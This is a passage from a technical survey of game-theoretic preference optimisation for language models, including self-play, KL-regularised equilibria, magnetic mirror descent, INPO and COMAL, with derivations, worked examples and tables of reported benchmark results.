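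In *GTR-Turbo*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used merged checkpoints as a teacher for an agent that works with images. A KL term rewarded the agent for reasoning like the merged model. On a card game whose goal is to form an expression equal to 24, the agent solved 53.5% of the tasks, compared with 44.5% when a much larger external model corrected its reasoning. Plain reinforcement learning reached only 3.5%, after the agent's reasoning became repetitive and incoherent. On household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator, the two teachers gave similar results, 15% with the merged model and 16% with the external one.

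Their formulas write the teacher as a weighted sum of policies, but the method combines the policies' parameters. The main version used TIES, which discards small parameter changes, finds the majority sign among the remaining changes to each parameter, and averages only the changes with that sign. A plain linear average also worked, though less well. With an EMA, the result depended on the decay. Giving half the weight to the newest checkpoint worked about as well as a uniform average, while giving it very little weight failed quickly because the early checkpoints dominated. These tasks have a fixed reward and no opponent, so they don't test for cycling.

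### A moving average as the reference policy

A developer can also maintain an EMA throughout training and use it as the reference policy in the KL penalty. WARP (Ramé et al., 2024) is an early example that also merged policies from separate training runs. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) applies the idea to models that reason step by step or use a search engine. It computes the penalty at each token, whereas WARP computes it over the whole response.

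They also work out when the moving reference is stable. Let g be the gradient of the reward and f the curvature of the KL divergence along one direction in parameter space (an eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix). With step size η and penalty strength β, the lag between the current parameters and their EMA approximately follows

lagₜ₊₁ = (λ − ηβf) · lagₜ + ηg

The effect of past lags dies out only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. For the direction with the largest curvature, this requires

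ηβf < 1 + λ

If ηβf is between λ and 1 + λ, the factor is negative and the lag overshoots in alternating directions before it settles. Its final value is ηg/(1 − λ + ηβf). With a fixed reference, λ equals one and the policy stops where the reward and the penalty balance. A moving reference keeps following the policy, so the penalty limits the policy's speed but does not stop it. The analysis assumes that g and f barely change over many steps. In a preference game that cycles, the gradient keeps turning as the opponent changes, so meeting the condition would not rule out a cycle.

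Zhang and Ba compared the moving reference with ordinary GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 29.7% to 34.5%. That is less than a third of the total gain to the paper's headline HotpotQA figure of 45.8%. The rest came after adding a second change, which computes the KL penalty exactly for the most likely tokens and estimates it for the others.

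WARP scored only 10.3% on HotpotQA in the same comparison. Zhang and Ba attribute this to its whole-response penalty, which penalises each token for divergence in all the tokens that follow it. The result is weak evidence of how WARP performs on the shorter chat responses Ramé and colleagues designed it for. All these tasks reward correct answers, so the reward stays fixed as the reference changes.

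### Can a weight average cancel a cycle?

None of these experiments shows that a weight average cancels cycling in a preference game. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that it would do so reliably. If the parameters move in a steady sine wave that repeats every P updates, an EMA with a long effective window of W updates reduces the size of the swings by a factor of about

1 / √(1 + (2πW/P)²)

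An averaging window one tenth as long as the cycle leaves 85% of the swing, a window of one cycle leaves 16%, and a window of about eight cycles leaves 2%. A uniform average over exactly one cycle would remove a steady swing completely, but mirror descent spirals outwards, so its swings grow. Late-weighted schemes therefore give the most weight to the policies furthest from the equilibrium.

A long enough window creates a different problem because it includes policies from opposite sides of the cycle. Their response probabilities differ most, so the weight average is least likely to resemble the average policy. Even if the parameters' swings cancel completely, the averaged weights may produce a policy that an opponent can exploit, such as (0.50, 0, 0.50) in the three-response game. Merging nearby checkpoints is safer but leaves most of the cycle in place.

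A weight average can still be a good policy, and the slower Nash-EMA run suggests that it sometimes beats the last policy. But the average policy's guarantee does not apply to a weight average, so a developer should treat it as one more candidate and test it against opponents trained to beat it.

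## Making the last policy converge with a fixed reference

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy makes multiplicative weights spiral inward instead of outward. The last policy then converges, so the developer can delete the earlier checkpoints. However, it converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, and opponents can still beat that policy in the original game.

### The regularised game

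Write μ for the reference policy and α for the strength of the penalty. In the regularised game, a player who submits π against π′ receives

P(π ≻ π′) − α · KL(π‖μ) + α · KL(π′‖μ)

Each player pays for straying from the reference and collects the opponent's penalty, so the two payoffs still sum to one. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the penalty makes each payoff strictly concave in the player's own policy, which leaves exactly one equilibrium, π_α. It has the same form as the KL-penalised solution for a fixed reward, with win rates as the rewards:

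π_α(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_α)/α)

The win rates depend on π_α itself, so finding it takes an iterative algorithm. In the three-response game with reference (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and α = 0.1, π_α is about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445). Against this policy, *a*, *b* and *c* have margins of 0.022, −0.068 and 0.029 over an even result. Dividing these margins by α, taking exponentials, multiplying by the reference probabilities and normalising gives back π_α.

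The original equilibrium is (0.364, 0.273, 0.364), so the penalty has moved probability from *a* to *c*. In the original game, *c* beats the regularised equilibrium 52.9% of the time, and the duality gap is 0.059. More training cannot remove this gap, because the policy has already reached the regularised equilibrium.

### Why the spiral turns inwards

Sokota and colleagues proved the fastest of the convergence rates in this section, for an algorithm they call magnetic mirror descent. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call the reference policy a magnet because it attracts every update. The next policy maximises

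Σ π(y) uₜ(y) − α · KL(π‖μ) − (1/η) · KL(π‖πₜ)

where uₜ(y) is the margin of y over the current policy. The solution is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [πₜ(y) · μ(y)^(ηα) · exp(η uₜ(y))]^(1/(1+ηα))

With α = 0 this is the ordinary multiplicative weights update. With a positive α, the exponent 1/(1 + ηα) shrinks the difference in log-probabilities between the current policy and the target. The game still pushes the policy sideways, so convergence depends on which effect is stronger. Comparing the update with the formula for π_α gives

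(1 + ηα) · KL(π_α‖πₜ₊₁) = KL(π_α‖πₜ) − KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ) − ηα · KL(πₜ₊₁‖π_α) + ηG

Here G is the contribution of the game. It would be zero if the policy had played against πₜ₊₁ instead of πₜ, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Its size therefore depends on how far the policy moves in the round. If d is the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities, and L is the largest margin of any response over another, G is at most L · d(π_α, πₜ₊₁) · d(πₜ₊₁, πₜ). By Pinsker's inequality, each KL divergence is at least d²/2. The two subtracted divergences are then large enough to cancel ηG whenever η ≤ α/L², and after k rounds

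KL(π_α‖π_k) ≤ (1/(1 + ηα))^k · KL(π_α‖π₀)

No margin can exceed one half, so the theorem allows a step of 4α in any preference game. In the three-response game L is 0.4, which allows steps up to 0.625 when α = 0.1. The table uses η = 1 to match the earlier run without a penalty. That step is larger than the theorem allows, but the policy still converges.

| Round | Policy with α = 0.1 | Divergence from π_α | Its gap in the original game | Gap without a penalty |
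|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.101 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10 | (0.20, 0.25, 0.55) | 0.023 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 20 | (0.31, 0.25, 0.44) | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 30 | (0.28, 0.30, 0.43) | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 40 | (0.27, 0.28, 0.45) | 0.0002 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

This guarantee hardly depends on the number of possible responses. The reference cannot beat π_α in the regularised game, which implies that KL(π_α‖μ) is at most 1/(2α). A run that starts at the reference with α = 0.1 therefore starts with a divergence of at most 5. With a step of 0.4, it needs at most 159 rounds to reduce the divergence to 0.01 in any preference game. This assumes a tabular policy and exact updates, with every response's win rate known.

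Sokota and colleagues also tested magnetic mirror descent with neural networks, in two board games with hidden information that are too large to solve exactly. They trained an opponent for 10 million steps to exploit each finished policy. The policies from magnetic mirror descent were harder to exploit than those from Neural Fictitious Self-Play or standard PPO, and longer training did not reliably make PPO's policy less exploitable. They tuned the penalty and step size for their method but left the others at default settings, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

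### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A stronger penalty makes the policy converge faster, but to a point further from the original equilibrium. Wang and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with trajectories on a small game. The table below shows the same trade-off for the three-response game, using the largest step that the theorem allows for each penalty.

| α | Regularised equilibrium | Best opponent | Gap in the original game | Rounds that guarantee half the divergence |
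|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.36, 0.27, 0.37) | a, 50.5% | 0.009 | 1,110 |
| 0.03 | (0.34, 0.27, 0.40) | a, 51.2% | 0.024 | 124 |
| 0.1 | (0.27, 0.28, 0.45) | c, 52.9% | 0.059 | 12 |
| 0.3 | (0.19, 0.38, 0.43) | c, 59.4% | 0.19 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.18, 0.47, 0.34) | c, 63.3% | 0.27 | 1 |

Reducing the penalty α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the gap about six times smaller, but the guarantee requires almost a hundred times as many rounds. This number grows like 1/α² because a weaker penalty shrinks the error less per unit of step size and also requires smaller steps.

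*NashDreamer* (2026) notes that with a fixed magnet the policy's exploitability stays bounded away from zero. The exception is a reference that is already an equilibrium of the original game, in which case the penalty moves nothing. A developer can also bound the gap without knowing the game. Because π_α is the best reply to itself in the regularised game, any opponent π′ satisfies

P(π′ ≻ π_α) ≤ ½ + α · (KL(π′‖μ) − KL(π_α‖μ))

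An opponent no further from the reference than π_α therefore wins at most half the time. Opponents further away can win more often, but only in proportion to α. With α = 0.0025, an opponent whose divergence from the reference is 10 wins at most 52.5% of the time. The bound is uninformative for an opponent that always gives the same long response, since its divergence from the reference may be in the hundreds.

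### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues changed the opponent as well as the update. Each round of their algorithm, Nash-MD, has three steps:

1. Form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, πₜ^μ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηα) · μ(y)^(ηα).
2. Find the win rate of each response against this mixture.
3. Apply multiplicative weights from the mixture, πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ^μ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ^μ)).

Suppose the current policy is (0.83, 0.05, 0.12), with η = 1 and α = 0.1. The mixture is then about (0.79, 0.07, 0.14), slightly closer to the reference. Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game would also start its update from this mixture but measure win rates against the current policy.

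Munos and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the divergence from π_α by at most 1 − ηα and adds at most 2η². The step must shrink over time to remove the added error. With ηₜ = 2/(α(t + 2)), the last policy satisfies

KL(π_α‖π_T) ≤ 8/(α²(T + 1))

For α = 0.1, Nash-MD's bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds, compared with 159 for magnetic mirror descent. Nash-MD may converge much faster than this bound implies. The theorem again assumes a tabular policy and exact win rates. Its constant does not depend on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which can be below 10^−510 in a language model. Munos and colleagues cite a rate that does depend on this probability for MTPO, a method for multi-turn conversations that plays against the current policy.

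The mixture, like the exact mirror descent update, needs rescaling over every possible response, so the language-model version samples from an approximation. This version also sets the reference's share of the mixture separately from the KL penalty. In the summarisation experiment that also tested Nash-EMA, the win rate against the reward-model baseline was 48.9% with no reference in the opponent's mixture, 59.8% with a share of 0.125, 50.1% with a share of 0.5, and 14.8% when the opponent was the reference alone.

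A small share of the reference seems to help, but the pattern is uneven. The win rate was 51.9% at a share of 0.25 and rose again to 56.1% at 0.375, which suggests that differences between runs were large. The model trained against the reference alone won 94.3% of its comparisons with the reference, while the one trained with a share of 0.125 won 98.2%. All the runs included a KL penalty, so the experiment does not measure the penalty's effect.

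### INPO

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, kept the current policy as the opponent and found a loss that needs no win-rate estimates. The exact update is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηα) · μ(y)^(ηα) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ))

To avoid the normalising constant, INPO works with pairs of responses sampled from the current policy. For a winning response w and a losing response l, let

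h = log(π(w)/π(l)) − ηα · log(μ(w)/μ(l)) − (1 − ηα) · log(πₜ(w)/πₜ(l))

Training minimises the average of (h − η/2)². Each label records only which response won, but averaging over many pairs recovers each response's win rate against the current policy, as in iterative IPO. Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact update is the unique minimiser of this loss.

The convergence theorem assumes that each round finds this minimiser. It also assumes that a single number B bounds |log(π(y)/μ(y))| for every response y and every policy π the run can produce. With the same shrinking steps as Nash-MD, the last policy's divergence from π_α is at most 32C²/(α²(T + 1)), where C is the larger of 1 and αB. If training can double the probability of each of 100 tokens in a response, B is at least 69. With α = 0.1, C is then at least 6.9, which makes the bound at least 48 times larger than it would be with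 C = 1.

The 2024 experiments ran for only three rounds, far too few for the theorem to apply. Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on example responses and used a preference model to label new responses. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 for general instructions and Arena-Hard for technical problems.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
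| Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO without the KL penalty | 41.6% | 36.5% |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO clearly beat the earlier methods, but it kept almost all of its advantage without the penalty. The penalty added about one point, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show whether this gain exceeds chance. The experiment also departed from the theory by training on the best and worst of eight responses, whereas the proof requires pairs drawn directly from the current policy. Choosing the best and worst through a tournament took 11 comparisons per prompt instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

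Liu and colleagues later ran INPO for 42 rounds on Qwen2-1.5B. Its best checkpoint beat the best from iterative IPO by 55.3% with a weaker penalty and by 51.8% with a stronger one. Performance declined after about 30 rounds in both runs, which they suspect was due to convergence or overfitting. Overfitting is the more natural explanation, because convergence alone would have produced a plateau.

### Responses that training never samples

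In practice, a policy learns only from the responses it samples, and it may never sample a strong response that the reference very rarely produces.

In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which this makes INPO fail. If the run samples fewer than δ · exp(1/(4α))/4 pairs in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy in it has a gap above a fixed constant. For example, 1.8 billion pairs are not enough when α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. At α = 0.1 the same formula gives less than one pair, so the problem arises only with weak penalties, which keep the regularised equilibrium close to the original.

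Other algorithms estimate the whole preference function from the data and compute the regularised equilibrium of the estimated game each round. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that, with a KL penalty, this approach keeps total regret proportional to log T without deliberate exploration. This works because the penalty keeps the equilibrium's probabilities within a bounded ratio of the reference's, so sampling near the reference eventually covers everything relevant. But this ratio can be as large as exp(1/α). Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, put the resulting factor in the regret bound at exp(9/α), which is above 10^39 for α = 0.1.

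Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor by assuming that the developer can sample responses covering every direction in a known feature space. They also show that with any strongly convex penalty, not only KL, the gap in the regularised game is at most proportional to the square of the error in the estimated preferences, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. The theorem contains no exponential factor, although Nan and colleagues describe the result as still exponential under a KL penalty. The theorem's weakness is its dependence on the number of features, d, which enters at least as d⁵, or 10¹⁵ for a thousand features.

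Nan and colleagues' own algorithm, ENPO, adds a second policy that searches for informative opponents by looking for responses on which the current policy could still differ most from some alternative, given the comparisons collected so far. An extra loss term keeps each new policy close to the last one. ENPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/α without estimating a separate preference model, but its guarantee no longer covers the last policy. The algorithm returns either the average policy or the iterate with the smallest gap. The number of samples it needs in round t grows like t³.

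Nan and colleagues tested DENPO, a version for language models that needs less computation, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each figure below is the mean AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate over three training runs of three rounds each. Before this training, the model scored 28.6%.

| Step size relative to the default | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 26.8% | 47.9% |

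DENPO tolerates large steps that make INPO worse than the untrained model. The two methods differ by only about two points at their best settings. The stabilising loss term could explain much of the result, since the experiment does not separate its effect from that of exploration. The training labels came from a reward model, so the experiment does not test the methods on cyclic preferences.

### Is the penalty a defect?

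Liu and colleagues object that the regularised equilibrium no longer wins at least half the time against every policy, which was the reason for solving the game. Wang and colleagues argue that it fails to reflect people's true preferences. Both groups treat the shift as a bias and remove it by resetting the reference during training.

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model may be most accurate on responses like those of the reference, which may have generated the model's training data, and some applications require the policy to stay close to one known to be safe. Zhang and colleagues likewise use the penalty to limit reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting the preference model's mistakes. Their experiment offers only weak support for this use, because removing the penalty lowered the score from GPT-4 Turbo by only about one point. GPT-4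 Turbo was not the preference model used in training, so its scores could have revealed such exploitation.

Liu and colleagues' guarantee applies to the game defined by the preferences the algorithm receives, while Munos and colleagues worry that these differ from what people actually prefer. If the preference model is wrong, its exact equilibrium can also be exploited under people's actual preferences, and a penalty may reduce or worsen this problem.

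In the three-response game, suppose the preference model gives *c* a 90% chance of beating *b* when the true figure is 60%. The exact equilibrium of the modelled game then has a true gap of 0.22, and the regularised equilibrium with α = 0.1 has a true gap of 0.13. The penalty helps because it moves probability from *a* to *c*, and the true equilibrium, (0.125, 0.375, 0.5), also has less *a* and more *c* than the equilibrium of the modelled game. If the error is instead in how often *b* beats *a*, with a true figure of 60% and a modelled figure of 90%, the exact equilibrium has a true gap of 0.16 and the regularised one 0.21. The penalty makes the gap larger here because it still moves probability from *a* to *c*, while the true equilibrium, (0.5, 0.375, 0.125), has more *a* and less *c*.

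Keeping the policy close to the reference is worthwhile when the reference is more reliable than the preference model on the responses where they disagree. A developer can check this by collecting new human comparisons of the trained policy's responses and measuring how far the preference model's accuracy drops on them relative to responses from the reference. If the drop is small, the case for a strong permanent penalty is weak.

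## Reaching the original equilibrium by moving the reference

A fixed KL penalty makes the last policy converge, but opponents can still beat the policy it converges to. Developers can address this by making that policy the new reference and solving the penalised game again. Each repetition brings the reference closer to the original equilibrium if they solve each game well enough before updating the reference.

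### A sequence of penalised games

The procedure has two loops:

1. Take the starting model as the reference μ.
2. Run mirror descent on the penalised game until the policy reaches the regularised equilibrium.
3. Make that policy the new reference and return to step 2.

A stage lasts from one change of reference to the next and usually contains many rounds. The table shows the three-response game with α = 0.1 when every stage runs to completion.

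| Stages completed | Reference (a, b, c) | Divergence from the original equilibrium | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.122 | 0.28 |
| 1 | (0.27, 0.28, 0.45) | 0.021 | 0.059 |
| 2 | (0.36, 0.24, 0.40) | 0.0042 | 0.050 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.26, 0.36) | 0.0008 | 0.014 |
| 4 | (0.37, 0.27, 0.36) | 0.0001 | 0.012 |

The divergence falls at a steady rate, while the gap falls unevenly because it also depends on the direction of the policy's error. After four stages, the best opponent wins 50.6% of the time. With a fixed reference, the best opponent would win 52.9% of the time however long training continued.

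### Why the divergence never rises

Let π be the solution of the game with reference μ, and let m(y) = P(y ≻ π) − ½ be the margin of response y against it. The formula for the regularised equilibrium gives

log π(y) − log μ(y) = m(y)/α − log Z

where Z is the normalising constant. Averaging both sides over π removes the margins, because a policy ties with itself, and leaves KL(π‖μ) = −log Z. Averaging over the original equilibrium π⋆ instead, and substituting for log Z, gives

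KL(π⋆‖π) = KL(π⋆‖μ) − KL(π‖μ) − (P(π⋆ ≻ π) − ½)/α

Neither subtracted term can be negative, since π⋆ wins at least half the time against any policy. The divergence therefore cannot rise for any α. In the first stage of the example, KL(π‖μ) is 0.101 and the last term is zero, so the divergence falls from 0.122 to exactly 0.122 − 0.101 = 0.021.

A completed stage is a multiplicative weights step of size 1/α, except that the win rates are against the policy the step produces instead of the one it starts from. In ordinary multiplicative weights, log Z is never negative, which pushes the policy away from the equilibrium. Here log Z equals −KL(π‖μ), so it pulls the policy towards the equilibrium.

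The identity also shows that the distances KL(π‖μ) the reference moves, summed over all stages, cannot exceed the initial divergence, so they shrink to zero. A reference that no longer moves solves its own penalised game, so every response to which it gives positive probability wins exactly half the time against it.

To conclude that this limit is an equilibrium, Liu and colleagues assume that some equilibrium uses every response the starting model can produce. This keeps all the probabilities away from zero, so no strong response can disappear. The assumption is hard to believe for a language model, though they call it mild. The model gives gibberish some small probability, so under the assumption gibberish would have to win half its comparisons against the equilibrium. The identity doesn't need the assumption. Wang and colleagues state their version of the theorem without it, requiring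 only that the first reference give every response positive probability.

Any positive α works in theory, but its size affects how many stages are needed. Close to the equilibrium of the three-response game, each completed stage divides the divergence by about 1 + 0.044/α², which is 5.4 for α = 0.1 and 1.5 for α = 0.3. The stronger penalty therefore needs more stages, though each takes fewer rounds.

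### Stages that end too early

Resetting after every round cancels the penalty, because the reference is always the current policy. The update becomes plain multiplicative weights, which spirals outwards. The number of rounds per stage determines whether the policy moves towards the equilibrium or away from it. The table gives the effect of one stage near the equilibrium of the three-response game, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.3.

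| Rounds per stage | Divergence is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 |
| 5 | 1.013 |
| 10 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.22 |
| solved exactly | 0.19 |

Stages of five rounds widen the gap, and stages of ten leave it roughly unchanged. Liu and colleagues ran COMAL, their version of the method, on this game with these settings and 25 rounds per stage. Over 200 stages the gap fell to around 10⁻¹¹, even though no stage came close to completion.

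Their general theorem for incomplete stages requires far more accuracy. The error at the end of stage t (the divergence from the exact solution to the actual policy) must be at most c²/(9t⁴), where c shrinks exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability falls. In the three-response game that probability is 3/11, and the first stage would need an error below about 10⁻²⁴. Mirror descent converges quickly on a penalised game, so it would reach this accuracy in around 900 rounds. If the smallest probability were 0.001, the same formula would require more than 60,000 rounds. The example shows that much less accuracy can be enough, but no theorem establishes how much less would be enough for a language model.

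### MPO

Wang and colleagues' method, magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), uses magnetic mirror descent within each stage. A developer cannot easily tell when the policy has reached the regularised equilibrium, so MPO changes the reference after a preset number of rounds. Wang and colleagues prove that MPO converges when each stage is solved exactly, and cite a theorem in their appendix for approximate solutions.

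The language-model version departs from this theory in a way that matters. To save memory, it keeps one frozen copy of the model as both the reference and the opponent, and replaces the copy at the end of each stage. The payoffs are then fixed during a stage, so a completed stage ends at

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/α)

These are win rates against the old policy, so the stage amounts to one ordinary multiplicative weights step of size 1/α. In the three-response game with α = 0.1, this step would move the policy from (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) to (0.04, 0.21, 0.75) and raise the divergence from 0.122 to 0.60. Solving the stage more accurately would not help, because the convergence theorem requires an opponent that is updated as the policy changes.

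In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to respond more safely in three stages, each with new prompts. A separate model scored responses to prompts from two safety datasets, with lower scores meaning safer text. GPT-4o also compared the trained models with the starting model.

| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
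| MPO, one stage | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% / 21.7% |
| MPO, three stages | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% / 9.6% |
| Same prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% / 15.7% |

Updating the opponent clearly helped, and an ablation with a fixed reference also did worse than the full method. But Wang and colleagues chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, and preferences on a single dimension are unlikely to form cycles. Stronger optimisation of that one dimension would produce the same results.

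A second experiment tested general ability. Four stages of training raised Llama-3-8B's average score on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard from 33.2 to 34.0. Neither experiment tested the final model against an opponent trained to beat it.

### COMAL on language models

Within each stage, COMAL runs INPO, the KL-penalised method, which uses the current policy as the opponent. In 2024 Liu and colleagues compared COMAL with their 42-round runs of INPO and iterative IPO on Qwen2-1.5B, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions. For each prompt the model wrote five responses, and a preference model picked the best and worst for training. The same preference model judged the finished policies on the AlpacaEval benchmark prompts.

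The first stage lasted 12 rounds. INPO with a weak penalty ("INPO-Small") had stopped improving by then, so COMAL made its current policy the new reference and continued from there. The table gives COMAL's win rates.

| Opponent | Best checkpoints | Last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| INPO-Small | 51.3% | 56.8% |
| INPO-Large (stronger penalty) | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the best COMAL checkpoint did not clearly beat the best INPO-Small checkpoint. COMAL's larger lead at the end of training suggests that it was more stable. The new reference may not explain this, because Liu and colleagues also made the penalty five times stronger when they changed the reference. Each INPO run kept the same penalty throughout.

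The ICLR 2026 version used larger models, trained for 18 rounds and reset the reference every six rounds, or one pass through the prompts. Its proof also covers approximate solutions, while the 2024 proof assumed exact ones. Liu and colleagues report these win rates for COMAL's final checkpoint against the best checkpoints from the INPO and iterative IPO runs.

| Opponent | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
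|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |

The Qwen2.5 result is better evidence for moving the reference than the Llama result. All the methods in the Qwen2.5 run used the same penalty strength throughout, whereas COMAL's penalty in the Llama run became fifty times stronger after the first stage. COMAL's lead of seven or eight points over the iterative methods on Qwen2.5 is also well outside the margin of error for the prompts.

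However, the preferences in this experiment could not form a cycle. Liu and colleagues simulated disagreement between annotators by averaging the predictions of two Bradley-Terry reward models with equal weight. Let d₁ and d₂ be the leads of response y over y′ according to the two models, and σ the logistic function that turns a lead into a win probability. Then y wins more than half the time when

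½σ(d₁) + ½σ(d₂) > ½

Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this is the same as σ(d₁) > σ(−d₂), or d₁ + d₂ > 0. The majority always prefers the response with the higher total reward. Liu and colleagues construct a cycle from two reward models weighted 60% and 40%, but it disappears when the weights are equal.

Unless responses tied, each prompt therefore had one response that beat all the others, and the equilibrium was to give that response every time. Plain multiplicative weights would also converge to it with a small enough step. COMAL may have optimised faster or more stably than its rivals, but the experiment did not test whether it prevents cycling. The 2024 experiment could have tested this because its preference model compared pairs directly, but Liu and colleagues do not report whether that model's preferences were cyclic.

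### What a winning record can show

A high win rate is poor evidence that a policy has converged to an equilibrium. In the three-response game, always playing *c* beats the initial policy 64% of the time but has a duality gap of 0.60. The true equilibrium wins exactly half the time against every policy.

The same holds in any game for an equilibrium that uses every available response, and COMAL's theorem assumes such an equilibrium. A policy at that equilibrium could not beat INPO 64% of the time, so in the results above the assumption was false, the policy was not at that equilibrium, or both. The assumption was certainly false in the 2026 experiment, because the equilibrium used one response per prompt.

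The nominal step size was also far above the limit in the convergence proof. Liu and colleagues prove convergence within a stage for step sizes of at most α/(α² + 0.5). With the weak penalty, α was about 0.0007, so the limit was about 0.0013, but the run used 500. As in the iterative IPO run, the network presumably moved much less than an exact update would have moved it, so six rounds are unlikely to have solved the penalised game.

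A different judge also changed the ranking. With GPT-4 as the judge, iterative IPO scored higher than COMAL in three of four comparisons.

| Benchmark | Model | COMAL | Iterative IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 42.9 |
| Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41.3 | 43.8 |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0 | 64.5 |

Most of these differences are small, and both benchmarks compare each model with a fixed opponent, so they cannot measure robustness to a new opponent. The results still suggest that part of COMAL's advantage was a better fit to the particular reward models used to train and evaluate it.

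### Nash Prox: a moving anchor beside a fixed reference

A moving reference no longer keeps the policy near a model that the developer trusts, which was the original reason for having one. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) keeps the fixed penalty and adds a second one. Each stage penalises the policy by α times its divergence from the original reference plus τ times its divergence from an anchor, the result of the previous stage. When the anchor stops moving, the second penalty no longer shifts the solution. The policy thus converges to the regularised equilibrium π_α, not the original equilibrium.

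The anchor is there to stabilise training. For a policy that a network represents, Tiapkin and colleagues can prove that ordinary self-play converges, but only when the penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. The anchor raises the total penalty within a stage from α to α + τ without changing the final target, but it slows progress from one stage to the next. If the developer solves it exactly, each stage divides the bound on the divergence from π_α by 1 + α/(2τ). With τ = 10α, that divisor is 1.05, so halving the bound takes about 14 stages.

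The proof allows each stage to end with a small error, and these errors keep the final divergence from shrinking to zero. It also assumes regularity conditions on the network that ensure a policy with a small gradient is close to optimal. A large language model may not satisfy these conditions.

Nash Prox, the practical version, uses an exponential moving average (EMA) of the trained model's weights as the anchor instead of resetting it explicitly. A stage corresponds roughly to the EMA's effective window, and Tiapkin and colleagues found that lengthening this window during training helps. The theorem covers only explicit resets, so the support for the moving average is experimental.

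The experiments trained LoRA adapters on a fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, using a 2-billion-parameter model to compare responses during training. A separate 27-billion-parameter model judged the results on new prompts, which is a fairer test than reusing the training judge. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons with the starting model, 56.3% with online IPO and 53.4% with online DPO. The last two figures have 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 points, so the lead on these prompts is real, but the intervals do not include variation between training runs.

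Online IPO also uses a fixed reference, so it differs from Nash Prox mainly in the anchor. Online DPO beat online IPO with a win rate of 52.8%, even though DPO assumes a Bradley-Terry reward and IPO does not. Cyclic preferences probably played little part in this experiment either. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of the comparison because they estimated it would take about a thousand GPU-hours per configuration.

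### Failures with ten gradient steps per round

The inner loop often contains another loop, because a network needs several gradient steps to approximate each mirror descent update. Chen and colleagues also tested MPO and ONPO in the December 2025 experiment where SPPO failed to converge with at most ten such steps. ONPO adds a prediction of the next payoffs to each update. The games had 10 responses for tabular policies and 100 for small neural networks.

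MPO and ONPO failed too. Chen and colleagues again suspect the cause was too few gradient steps, but they considered taking more too slow to be practical.

There are two other possible explanations for MPO's result. First, it changed its reference every 1,000 rounds, with a penalty of only 0.001. At that strength, the theorem for a fixed reference guarantees a halving of the divergence only after about 170,000 rounds. Second, Chen and colleagues followed the formula with a frozen opponent, for which a perfectly solved stage would be a multiplicative weights step of size 1,000, so more gradient steps might have made no difference. The result is a good reason not to run MPO in this form, but it is weaker evidence about moving the reference with a current opponent, since the test did not include COMAL.

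### Deciding when to move the reference

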